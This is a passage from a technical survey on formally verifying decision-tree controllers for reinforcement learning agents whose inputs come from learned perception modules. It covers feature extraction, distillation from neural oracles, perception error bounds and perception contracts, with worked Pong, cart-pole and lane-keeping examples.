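All these errors measure the distance between the network and the generated function. Neither was compared with the simulator's true state. For any position,

|network − truth| ≤ |network − function| + |function − truth|,

and the table covers only the first term on the right. If the function mistakes a tree for the skier, as the detector in the previous experiment did, a network that copies it perfectly has an error of zero and still reports the tree's position.

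Such mistakes are plausible because the language model wrote its function from example images whose regions another model had labelled, sometimes wrongly. In the published Skiing examples, the skier is sometimes labelled as decoration, or a stray patch as the skier. Li and colleagues found that the resulting functions still worked well across frames, but they give no error rate.

Agreement among the 50 functions offers some protection against mistakes in Skiing, where 36 gave the same output. In BabyAI, 37 of the 50 returned constant values and another four crashed. At most two of the remaining nine agreed with each other. In Highway, the choice also rested on two functions, out of five. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to different ways of scaling relative distances, which would be harmless. Even so, a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the functions share.

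The extraction could have been checked directly, because BabyAI and Highway both provide their full state as numbers and OCAtari lists the objects in Skiing. Training a second control tree on these true values would also have shown how much the extraction reduced performance, as in the Pong and Boxing experiments.

Li and colleagues instead report the return, and only in a chart. They tested each policy five times. In all three environments, the control tree did better than an ordinary neural network that read the same features, and came close to a convolutional network that learned directly from images. A tree could hardly do this well if its features were unrelated to the true state, so the results are indirect evidence that the extraction works. They provide little evidence about rare errors, which barely affect an average return.

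An earlier version of the method, called SILVA, divided images by colour and contour instead of using Segment Anything, and its tests included Boxing. The network's mean squared error in Boxing reached 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eleven times the largest error in Skiing and corresponds to a typical miss of 15% of the range. So Boxing was the harder game for this extractor too, although the comparison was again with generated code.

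The method still needs some human help. The researchers wrote a detailed description of each environment. The one for Highway, for example, explains that lane width must be measured between the lane markings, not estimated from the size of a car. They also adapted the code for speeds by hand to use the network's output.

iTRACE handles missing objects more carefully than the SCoBots relation extractor, at least in BabyAI. When the ball is out of view, the network sets its visibility to 0 and places it at (0, −5), behind the agent, where no visible ball can be. The tree can therefore distinguish a missing ball from a nearby one, and in a published example it responds by turning left to search.

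### Successors from 2026

More capable language models can also act as the controller. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) has vision-language models play Atari games with different inputs. In one version, the model receives only object coordinates from the console's memory. In another, it receives the screen, lists the objects it sees with their coordinates and a confidence score for each, and then chooses an action using both the screen and its list. This is close to the comparison between true and learned objects in Pong and Boxing, and the paper examines how the quality of the model's list affects its play. However, the controller is a large neural network, so there are no rules to verify.

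*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) uses no neural network in the finished controller. AI agents write a program in advance, which then plays unchanged. One such program, 153 lines long, plays a game of sliding and merging tiles. It samples the screenshot's colours at fixed points, identifies the tile in each position, simulates the possible moves and presses a key. In one recorded frame, it predicted that moving up would merge two tiles and that moving left would change nothing, so it moved up. The program never accesses the game's internal state, and a person can read the perception code as easily as the decision rule. But the sampling points and colours are fixed, so the program works only with this rendering of the game.

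## Can a tree over unnamed neural features be verified?

A tree over unnamed neural features can be verified only in a narrow sense. The trees in this section get their input from an encoder, the part of a neural network that condenses the screen image into a short list of numbers. These numbers have no names, unlike the outputs of the detectors in the previous section, such as the ball's position. A verifier can prove which action the tree chooses for any given numbers, but it cannot prove that the agent never misses the ball, because nobody knows which numbers a missed ball produces or how the numbers change from one step to the next.

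### Sixteen numbers from the oracle's encoder

The Atari trees in *ReShap*, a paper from November 2026, take 16 such numbers as input, F₁ to F₁₆. The researchers ran each trained oracle for 1,000 episodes, recorded the 16 numbers and the oracle's action at every step, and fitted a decision tree to the records. They also fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The table shows each model's return as a share of the oracle's. The LunarLander models take physical quantities as input and need no encoder.

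| Game | Oracle | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The table leaves out the A2C oracles for the two Atari games, because they only ever repeated one action and copying them is trivial.

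The other Atari trees did well even though they were trained only on the oracle's own games, without DAgger. But the scores are for the full trees, which can have thousands of leaves when grown on 1,000 episodes. The printed trees are cut to a depth of three and have at most eight leaves, so a reader who follows one is not following the controller that was scored.

Two of the same researchers had fitted trees to fewer states in an October 2025 paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features, to find one borderline state for each pair of actions. That gives 36 states for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions of Road Runner. The oracle labelled these states, and the researchers fitted the trees to them alone.

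The two papers also show how little a feature's number means. Both have a tree for a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, but the earlier tree starts by comparing feature 12 with 14,173, and the later one by comparing F₁₃ with 0.81. In the user study in *ReShap*, the later paper, 50 people were given feature values and asked for the tree's action. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the earlier tree and not the one printed in *ReShap*, so the study probably used the wrong tree. Either way, participants could answer by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what any feature represents.

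### High agreement can go with poor play

On LunarLander, the tree distilled from the DQN oracle agreed with it in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression agreed with the oracle in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. These percentages exaggerate the contrast if the oracle scored low, and *ReShap* describes it as one of the weaker agents, but the regression still landed better than the tree despite copying the oracle less faithfully. Similarly, in the 2025 paper, a logistic regression with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7% fidelity beat its oracle in Road Runner.

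As in the corridor example, the effect of the disagreements depends on where they fall. A lander may agree with its oracle for almost the whole descent and then fire the wrong engine just above the ground. The T²ε bound for plain imitation doesn't rule out such a failure either. If the researchers measured the 22% disagreement on the oracle's own states, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss after five steps. Safety is a claim about every state the controller can reach, so even 99% agreement would not establish it.

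### Separate features for separate objects

*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced an intermediate approach called RAMi (represent and mimic). Its encoder divides the image into objects. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird between pillars, these are the background, the pillars and the bird. The encoder then represents each object with a few variables and is trained to make them vary independently of one another.

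RAMi's tree predicts the advantage of an action, which is Q(s,a) − V(s). Where CART chooses one split at a time, RAMi searches through many sequences of splits and penalises large trees. The table shows the number of leaves:

| Input and method | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, CART | 1,007 | 705 | 642 |
| Object features, CART | 204 | 375 | 315 |
| Object features, RAMi's search | 62 | 76 | 83 |

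The object features alone cut the number of leaves by about half to four fifths. The smallest trees predicted the advantages at least as well as the largest ones.

Liu and colleagues named the variables afterwards by changing one at a time and watching how the decoder redrew the scene. Changing one variable moved the bird closer to a pillar or further away. After seeing such sequences, all 12 participants in a small study identified what the variables stood for.

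This comes closer to a verifiable input than F₁ to F₁₆, but the sequences only show which picture the decoder generates for a given value. A proof about a controller requires knowing which value the encoder produces for a given screen, including unusual screens. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to have a clear meaning in every game.

RAMi was designed to explain an oracle. Its tree could not directly replace one because the encoder takes the reward as input, along with the image and the action, and an agent doesn't know the reward before it acts. The published scores therefore measure how well the tree predicts advantages, not how well it plays.

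### What a verifier can prove about F₁₃

The printed Ms. Pac-Man tree for PPO picks action 7 whenever F₁₃ is above 0.81, F₇ is at most 1.97 and F₁₁ is at most 20.08. A verifier can prove this immediately, and can prove a similar rule for each leaf of the unpruned tree. It can also calculate a robustness radius, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. In the paper's example state, F₁₃ is 6.81, F₇ is 0.00 and F₁₁ is 11.71. F₇ is closest to its threshold, so the printed tree's action stays the same as long as no feature changes by more than 1.97. As in Pong, this radius cannot be converted into an allowable change to the image, and here it has no known meaning in the game either.

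A proof about the game needs information that the tree doesn't contain. The toy Pong proof could describe a missed ball and the ball's motion in the same variables that the tree read. With encoder features, the proof would need the set of all 16-number lists that a missed ball can produce, and a rule that gives the next list from the current one and the action. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that safety properties are also hard to define in terms of images, and an encoder that learned only to support good play does not solve this problem.

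### What the interface has to supply

For a closed-loop proof, the interface between perception and controller has to supply three things:

1. Meaning: a known correspondence between feature values and physical states, so that someone can write down which values are unsafe.
2. Known dynamics: a rule for how the features change after each action.
3. An error bound: a limit on how far the features and the predicted changes can be from the truth in any state the proof covers.

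Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, combine the first two in one equation. Let z be the list of features, v a function that translates it into physical variables, dyn the learned rule for the features and dyn_phys the real laws of motion. Then the features are physically interpretable if

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)).

In Pong, this means that advancing the features by one step and then reading off the ball's position must give the same result as reading off the state first and then moving the ball. Peper and colleagues argue that without this correspondence, calculating which features a system can reach guarantees nothing about its physical behavior.

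The third item is necessary because learned rules are never exact. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that formal reasoning about a distilled model gives guarantees only if the distillation comes with error bounds.

A perfect rule for the features is not enough, however, if the encoder has discarded something that matters for safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. The system is safe as long as

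h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

is at least 0, where ℓ is a positive constant. The controller does nothing, so x₁ stays at 0, while x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly 0. In one run x₂ starts at 0 and h remains 1 forever. In another it starts slightly higher and h eventually falls without limit. The encoder's output is 0 throughout both runs, and a model that predicts "no change" is always right. No tree or monitor that sees only this output can tell the two runs apart.

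The same thing can happen on cart-pole. Mootz and colleagues used an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. Two runs produced identical features, yet the cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other.

They also trained two types of encoder for cart-pole, 30 of each. Both types learned to imitate an expert controller, and the second type also had to keep the cart's position readable from the features. The two imitated the expert equally well. Mootz and colleagues then applied a bound of the form

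h ≥ −(σ + D),

where σ is the cost of errors in the learned dynamics and D is the largest drop in safety between states that the encoder cannot distinguish. A useful guarantee needs σ + D to be smaller than the safety margin available. This held for 29 of the 30 encoders of the second type. It held for none of the 29 usable encoders of the first type, although all 29 kept the cart on the track in every test. The size of the errors in the dynamics did not reveal the difference, but D did, with a median of 0.80 for the first type and 0.03 for the second.

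The experiment was very different from Atari, since the encoders received the physical state instead of images. The researchers also estimated both costs from samples, so even the 29 successes are not certificates. But the experiment does show that an encoder can be good enough for imitation and still be useless for a proof.

### Building verification into the encoder

Most features can remain unnamed if the properties to be checked have labels and there is a model of how the features change, with an estimate of its error. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) distilled neural oracles into policies that take a short binary code as input, and formally verified them. A few bits of each code are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", which the environment supplies, and the rest are unnamed. The method also learns the probability of moving from one code to another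 and estimates from samples how wrong these probabilities are, with a stated level of confidence.

For cart-pole, the model had 512 codes and gave a failure probability of 3.2%, with later failures counting slightly less. For LunarLander it had 16,384 codes and gave 7.0%. These figures describe the learned model. The published bound on the average gap between model and reality is at least

γL / (1 − γ),

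where L is the error in the transition probabilities and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. With the reported errors of 0.40 and 0.13, this comes to about 40 for cart-pole and 13 for LunarLander. Since two probabilities can differ by at most 1, the bounds are too loose to support either failure figure. The tests also used states of two to eight numbers and no images.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) restricts the functions that the encoder can represent so that results about the codes also hold for the original system. Both methods shape the encoder for verification during training, whereas the encoder in *ReShap* was trained only to play.

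### What these trees are good for

Trees over unnamed features do help show which part of a policy is difficult. Once the encoder has processed the screen, a tree on 16 numbers recovers nearly all of the oracle's return in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and even plain weighted sums recover at least 74%. The same kind of tree would do very poorly on 28,224 pixels. So in these games most of the difficulty is in the encoder, and checking the tree alone covers the easier part of the controller.

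Someone might still name the features later. *ReShap* acknowledges that its features lack meaning and proposes, as future work, using vision-language models to obtain meaningful ones. The cart-pole encoders suggest how such names could mislead. For the encoders trained only to imitate, Mootz and colleagues later fitted a formula that estimates the cart's position from the features. Its typical error was 14 centimetres on a track 4 metres wide, which seems small enough to call the result "cart position", but some pairs of states had nearly identical features even though the cart was near the centre of the track in one and about 1.5 metres away in the other.

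## What does a proof about the symbolic controller leave unproved?

A proof about a symbolic controller shows that the system stays safe when the decision tree receives the true state. In the deployed system, the tree receives a perception module's estimate of the state, and the proof does not show that this estimate is correct. The safety result still holds if the module's errors never change the tree's action. If they do change it, the proof no longer establishes safety, though the system may still be safe.

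### The verified loop and the deployed loop

Let s be the current state, s′ the next state, f the laws of motion and T the tree. In the deployed system, a camera g produces an image that depends on the state and the environment e, which includes lighting and weather. A perception module h turns the image into features.

| Verified loop | Deployed loop |
|---|---|
| s′ = f(s, T(s)) | s′ = f(s, T(h(g(s, e)))) |

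If the tree uses only some of the state variables, T(s) is the action it picks from the true values of those variables. If a module calculates speeds, it also needs earlier positions, so s has to include the stored positions.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra tested three conventional controllers in the CARLA driving simulator, with and without learned perception. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front, in 54 scenarios that combined the three controllers with three road shapes and six types of weather. When the controllers received true values from the simulator, the car finished all 54 safely. When neural networks estimated those values from camera images, the car hit the one in front or left its lane in 45 of the same scenarios, with the same controllers. The nine safe runs were all in clear weather. Miao and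 colleagues deliberately chose extreme conditions for the rest, so the proportion does not indicate how often such a system would fail on ordinary roads.

### When the proof carries over

The verified result carries over completely if

T(h(g(s, e))) = T(s)

for every state s that the verified loop can reach and every environment e that occurs. Both loops then start in the same state, take the same action and arrive in the same next state, where the argument repeats. They visit the same states, so if the verified loop never reaches an unsafe one, neither does the deployed loop. Perfect perception, h(g(s, e)) = s, is enough for this but not necessary. If the tree only tests whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, the module can misplace the ball by any amount that leaves it on the correct side.

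Some properties carry over even when perception is wrong, because they hold for every input the tree or program could receive. For example, Verma and colleagues proved limits on their racing program's steering command that hold even if the reported track position is wrong, as long as it stays between −1 and 1, a range that software can enforce.

The proof depends on more than accurate perception. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions behind most safety proofs for machines. The designers must know the symbolic state of the world, at least within an error bound, which actions every agent might take, including other drivers, and the dynamics well enough to predict what those actions do. Even with perfect perception, a mistake about the other agents or the dynamics undermines what was proved about the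 control loop.

### Why robustness at single states is not enough

The condition above resembles the robustness that Bastani and colleagues calculated for their Pong tree. If no feature is off by more than ε, and the tree's radius at the current state is larger than ε, the tree takes the right action. The five radii they calculated were all at least 0.5, so errors of up to 0.4 in every feature would not have changed any of those five decisions.

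But the radius cannot stay above 0.4 everywhere. Suppose a tree reads the difference between the ball's position and the paddle's, and moves the paddle right if the difference is positive and left otherwise. The radius is 3 when the ball is 3 units to the right of the paddle, falls to 0.2 when the ball is 0.2 units to the right, and shrinks to zero as the difference approaches zero. Every tree that uses more than one action has such boundaries, and any continuous set of states that extends across one contains states with arbitrarily small radii. A good controller may even spend most of its time near such a boundary, since keeping the paddle under the ball keeps the difference near zero.

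Requiring robustness in every state would therefore rule out every useful tree, including the safe ones. When the ball is 0.1 units from the paddle's centre, for example, a small move in either direction still leaves the paddle under the ball. Safety depends on what happens after a wrong action, which the robustness radius does not measure.

### Following every action the tree might take

The sound approach is to collect all the actions that the tree could take within the error set around s:

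A(s) = {T(z) : every feature of z is within ε of its true value in s}.

The verifier then follows f(s, a) for every action a in A(s), not only for T(s). If none of the resulting paths reaches an unsafe state, the deployed loop is safe as long as the error never exceeds ε. This holds whether the errors are random, constant or chosen by an opponent, because the verifier has covered every combination.

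For a tree, this would take only a small change to the method of König and colleagues, whose verifier splits a set of states along the leaves' boxes. Widening each box by ε on every side before splitting would allow for perception error. If the tree's action changes at a ball height of 5 and ε is 0.5, the verifier has to follow both actions for all heights between 4.5 and 5.5. This adds branching, and even with exact inputs, the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts to improve and certify a cart-pole tree and never completed a proof for 200 steps.

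*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a related procedure for networks. It divides the state space into cells, uses a verification tool to find every action the network could take in each cell, and splits the cells that allow several. Splitting removes the branches caused by coarse cells but not those caused by perception error, because within ε of a threshold both actions remain possible however small the cell is.

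*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the same principle to an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images, then calculated whether the aircraft could leave the runway within 20 seconds if the error at every moment were the worst possible within a chosen bound. From the intended starting point, they could prove that it would stay on the runway for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. About one image in 300 had a larger error, and the proof does not apply to a run that contains one.

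### Toy Pong with a faulty detector

In toy Pong, the player loses if the ball lands 4 or more units from the paddle's centre. For simplicity, suppose that the ball falls vertically and the paddle moves 1 unit per step. Suppose also that a proof guarantees that the ball lands within 1 unit of the paddle's centre. The published proof guarantees only that the paddle hits the ball, so the real margin may be smaller.

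If the detector reports the ball 3 units too far to the right in every frame, the paddle moves exactly as it would for a real ball at the reported position, because a vertical fall away from the walls is the same in every column. The paddle therefore ends up within 1 unit of the reported position, which is between 2 and 4 units from the real ball, and the player loses at 4. In general, a constant bias of b units allows a distance of up to 1 + |b|, so the guarantee holds when |b| < 3 and fails when |b| = 3.

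Lost frames can have the same effect. Suppose the ball is in column 10, the paddle is at 9, and three steps remain. The detector loses the ball in all three frames, and the software records each missing position as 0. A tree that follows the ball then moves the paddle left three times, to 6, and the ball lands 4 units away. If the paddle is still approaching the ball, two lost frames are enough. With two steps left and the paddle at 7, the correct moves would bring it to 9, but the false zeros cause the tree to move it to 5.

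Other ways of recording a missing ball fail in other situations. The relation extractor that Grandien and colleagues used would record the distance between ball and paddle as zero. If the tree then keeps the paddle still, three lost frames do no harm when the paddle is at 9. But if the paddle is at 6 and has to move during those frames to reach the ball, it stays there, 4 units short. Keeping the ball's last known position would work if the ball falls vertically, but not if it moves sideways.

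### How errors grow in velocity, acceleration and jerk

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong also reads velocity, acceleration and jerk. If the software calculates these by subtracting successive positions, position errors grow with every subtraction. Let x₀ be the latest position, x₁ the one before it, and so on:

| Feature | Calculation | Largest error if each position is off by at most d | Standard deviation if position errors are independent with standard deviation σ |
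|---|---|---|---|
| Position | x₀ | d | σ |
| Velocity | x₀ − x₁ | 2d | 1.4σ |
| Acceleration | x₀ − 2x₁ + x₂ | 4d | 2.4σ |
| Jerk | x₀ − 3x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | 8d | 4.5σ |

The largest errors occur when the position errors alternate between +d and −d. In the jerk, for instance, they add up to d + 3d + 3d + d.

The published radii therefore allow much smaller position errors than they seem to. A radius limits the change in every feature, including the jerk. If the features are in pixels and the software works as assumed here, the largest radius, 2.8, is guaranteed to cover errors of only up to 0.35 pixels in the paddle's position, and the smallest, 0.5, covers only about 0.06 pixels.

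A constant bias cancels in each subtraction, so the velocity, acceleration and jerk are correct and only the position is wrong. Software that checks whether the ball moves smoothly could detect alternating errors, but it would not detect the bias of 3 in the toy example.

### A safety theorem that assumes correct detection

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns from images and still has a safety theorem. A neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions from the image. Before an action takes effect, an object detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a symbolic monitor checks the action against them. If the action fails the check, the system picks a random one that passes. The researchers derived the monitor from a model they had verified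 with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Like a proof about a decision tree, the proof about this monitor concerns the numbers it receives.

In their simplest example, an agent must not run into an obstacle. The monitor allows an acceleration a only if

2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aτ² + 2τv),

where D is the reported distance to the obstacle, v the agent's speed, B its braking power, τ the longest time between two decisions and ε the allowance for perception error. The condition means that, after subtracting ε from the distance, the agent has room to accelerate for one period and then brake to a stop.

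Suppose the agent moves at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and decides every half second. Coasting for one period and then stopping takes 15 metres, so with an allowance of 1 metre, the agent may coast while the reported distance is more than 16 metres. If the detector reports 16.5 metres but the true distance is 14.5, the monitor allows the agent to coast. The agent then hits the obstacle even if it brakes fully at the next decision.

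The theorem rules this out by assuming that the detector places every object within a known distance of its true position. It also assumes a safe starting state, at least one safe action in every later state, and correct models of the environment and the agent. Hunt and colleagues describe these assumptions as mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but the one about the detector is hard to accept without evidence because it excludes every missed object and every large error. Strictly, the theorem's conclusion also concerns the detected positions, not the true ones. Only the assumed error bound connects the two, and the safety rule has to leave enough margin for that error. If each object's position can be off by up to ε, the distance between two objects can be off by up to 2ε.

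The assumption about the environment model also depends on perception, because the proof requires the detected positions to move as the model predicts. The detected position of a stationary object can jump by up to 2ε between two readings, even when both are within the bound. If the model treats the object as fixed, such a jump violates the assumption.

The experiments compared the system with PPO without a monitor. The figures are medians over at least four training runs:

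| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clear up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The detector was evidently accurate enough for these four tasks, which have very simple graphics. It was trained on images made by pasting the tasks' own objects onto their own backgrounds, using a single picture of each. Its accuracy here is much weaker evidence of how well detection would work on images from an outdoor camera, where objects and backgrounds vary. Hunt and colleagues call absolute safety with untrusted perception "epistemologically challenging" and propose strengthening the detector against adversarial images as a next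 step.

### Failures that a bound on position error leaves out

An error bound limits the difference between an object's reported and true positions. It doesn't apply when the detector misses an object or invents one, because one of the two positions doesn't exist. If the detector misses the obstacle in the example above, the monitor has no distance to check and allows full acceleration. If the detector invents an obstacle 3 metres ahead, no action passes the check, so the system has no safe replacement to choose from. In a fixed-length list sorted by distance, such as the one in SCoBots, an invented object near the player also pushes farther objects of the same type down one place, so the tree reads their correct positions from the wrong slots.

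A per-frame error rate doesn't show whether errors come in runs. Suppose a detector misses the ball in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses all of the last three frames before a landing about once in 8,000 landings. But if the ball lands every 60 frames and the detector misses it only in the last three, when it is close to the paddle, the miss rate is still 5% and the detector loses the ball before every landing.

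Tests with random errors have a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trips of a lunar rover from each of many starting states, with random errors in its estimated position and heading. The trips missed many of the unsafe states that a worst-case calculation found. The results had settled after a tenth of the trips, so running more would hardly have helped. This is probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while a collision may require errors that keep pushing the rover the same way.

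A measured bound also may not hold for unusual images, because it depends on the images in the test. Suppose a detector stays within its bound on 1,000 independent test images. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which at 30 images per second means a failure about every 11 seconds. This calculation also assumes that the test images match the conditions of use. According to *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), they never match exactly, and neural perception errors need not follow a simple pattern such as Gaussian noise.

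Adversarial changes make average error rates irrelevant, because an opponent can search for an image that makes the module fail. Fulton and colleagues observe that earlier work on verifying image networks concentrated on this threat, although other properties also matter, many of which extend over time. For example, an object that passes behind another should not vanish from the system's record, and no object should move in a physically impossible way. Current tools are poorly suited to such properties because tools for image networks can handle large inputs but ignore time, while tools for control systems handle time but typically work with models of 10 to 15 equations.

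The feature list may also omit relevant facts. Whether a verifier can detect the omission depends on its model of the dynamics. Suppose a tree for Seaquest does not read the submarine's oxygen level. If the model includes oxygen, the verifier can find a run in which the level reaches zero. If the model also omits oxygen, the verifier can prove the tree safe, but only for a version of the game in which the submarine doesn't need oxygen. Perfect detection of every listed object would not reveal this mistake.

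Proving the perception module correct would require a formal definition of the correct output for each image. *CAMUS* (2019) gives the example of a car that must detect and avoid all pedestrians in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. Nobody has defined exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can write this property as a formula over pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to the lack of symbols in a pixel array, since a formal specification consists of symbols.

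Avoiding the definition by letting the environment produce almost any image could make verification useless, because models that include impossible behaviour tend to generate too many false alarms, as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warns. *VERIFAI* (2019) instead analyses perception as part of the whole loop, against a requirement for the whole system, such as that a car never hits anyone. This requires no definition in terms of pixels, because the simulator records each pedestrian's position, but the results then concern simulated pedestrians.

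Atari games are easier in this respect than streets, which have no program that generates their images. The game's own code draws the ball, so g is a known program and "an image with the ball at this position" has an exact meaning.

### What a conditional proof is still good for

Even a proof that assumes correct perception rules out faults in the controller. The toy Pong tree missed some balls near the walls despite perfect inputs, and one cart-pole tree failed from 12 of 100 million starting states; better perception would have fixed neither fault. If a proof covers the controller and the model of the dynamics is right, the deployed system can fail only after a perception error changes the tree's action. In a simulator, engineers can compare T(h(g(s, e))) with T(s) at each step and find the first step where they differ.

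Verifiers can also help repair faults. König and colleagues trace each failure back to the earlier states that led to it and train the tree further from there. They tested this on MountainCarContinuous, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees provably reached the top from every starting point. After at most five rounds of further training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree with a complete proof for 200 steps. Further training from ordinary starting points did the same in 46 of 60 runs, so the traced failures account for only part of the improvement.

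Testers can also use the proof to choose which perception errors to test for. In the toy Pong example, they would have to show that any constant bias stays below 3 units and that the detector does not lose the ball in two or more frames just before it lands. Errors while the ball is still rising matter less because the paddle has time to recover, but an average detection score counts all these frames equally.

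Sometimes changing the controller is the better remedy. When Lin and colleagues widened the error bound for the taxiing aircraft to cover 99.7% of the observed errors, the original controller let the aircraft leave the runway in the worst case. Changing the controller's two weights kept the aircraft on the runway under the same errors.

The alternative to a conditional proof is to rely entirely on tests of the complete system. Fulton and colleagues consider this unworkable for self-driving cars because it would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and even a slight modification would mean starting again. With a conditional proof, a new camera needs new perception tests, and a new tree needs a new proof, which took less than five seconds for toy Pong. But a new tree may also need new perception tests, because it leads the system into different states and the old tests may contain few images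 of them.

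## Can perception error be bounded and carried into the proof?

Engineers can prove that a controller tolerates perception errors up to a certain size, and they can measure how often a perception module's errors stay within that size. The measurement is a statistical estimate from sample images, so the combined result is weaker than a proof. It holds for a stated share of cases, and only if the images seen in use resemble the sample. The table compares three ways of doing this.

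| Approach | Proved | Measured | If deployment images differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | the system is safe if every estimate lies in an allowed set | how often estimates lie in the set | the measured share no longer applies |
| Probabilistic abstraction | the chance of failure, given certain error rates | the error rates | the computed chance may be wrong |
| Conformal prediction | a new error stays below a bound with a stated probability, if new cases resemble the sample | the errors in the sample | the stated probability no longer applies |

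### How much error a safe controller can tolerate

A perception contract assigns each true state a set of allowed estimates, and it must meet two conditions. Correctness means that the system stays safe as long as every estimate is in the allowed set. Engineers can prove this from the controller and the laws of motion. Conformance means that the perception module's estimates are in the allowed set. Engineers can only test this, because they have no formula for the images each state produces.

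The simplified Pong example from the previous section shows where the allowed set comes from. In that example, the ball falls vertically, the paddle moves 1 unit per step towards the side where the ball appears to be, and the player loses at a distance of 4 units or more. Let D be the true distance between ball and paddle, and m the number of moves left. The player can still catch the ball if D < 4 + m, so each move must leave a distance below 3 + m.

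A move towards the ball always achieves this. A move in the wrong direction increases the distance to D + 1, which is acceptable if D < 2 + m. Since m is at least 1, a wrong move does no harm when D is below 3. The tree moves the wrong way only when the error in the ball's relative position is at least D. So if that error always stays below 3 units, the player never misses a ball that was within reach, however the error changes from frame to frame.

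The contract allows almost 3 units even where the tree's robustness radius is zero, because it ignores changes of action that do no harm.

### Lane keeping

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, used this idea for a simulated electric car that has to stay in its lane. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and further software converts them into the car's distance from the lane's centre and its heading relative to the lane. A standard formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle. The method has four steps:

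1. Find an invariant for the car with perfect perception, meaning a set of safe states that the car never leaves once it is inside.
2. Divide the invariant into regions.
3. In each region, fit a linear formula that predicts the perception module's estimate from the true values. The formula absorbs any consistent bias.
4. Find the estimate closest to this prediction that would make the car leave the invariant at the next step. The allowed set is a ball around the prediction with a radius just below that distance.

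The centre of each allowed set therefore comes from data and its size from the safety requirement. The researchers also inserted the contract into the C code for the controller and the car's motion and verified the result with CBMC, a program-checking tool.

Hsieh and colleagues then measured what share of the module's actual estimates fell inside the allowed sets. The share was above 90% in some conditions but much lower in parts of the state space, which they attribute to their strict invariant. They also warn against reading the share as a probability of safe driving, because their test images covered all positions and headings equally, while a real car spends more time in some than in others.

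The strict invariant required the car to move closer to the centre, or align itself better, at every step. When the car is almost centred, a tiny error can put it on the wrong side of the line and break this rule. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) dropped the requirement for cars already close to the centre and well aligned. The number of regions in which every training image led to a safe action rose from 22 to 30 out of 40.

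Astorga and colleagues also replaced the balls with small decision trees that take the true and estimated values as input and determine whether the error is allowed. These trees do not steer the car. One of them covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and heading back towards it. One of its branches allows any estimate in which the heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) and the distance and heading errors add up to less than 0.163. Both limits apply only to errors that would steer the car further left, because errors in the other direction steer it back towards the centre. A ball has to treat both directions alike, so it excludes many harmless errors. In the regions that contained some unsafe images, the balls covered on average only 51% of the safe training estimates, while the trees covered practically all of them wherever the method found a tree.

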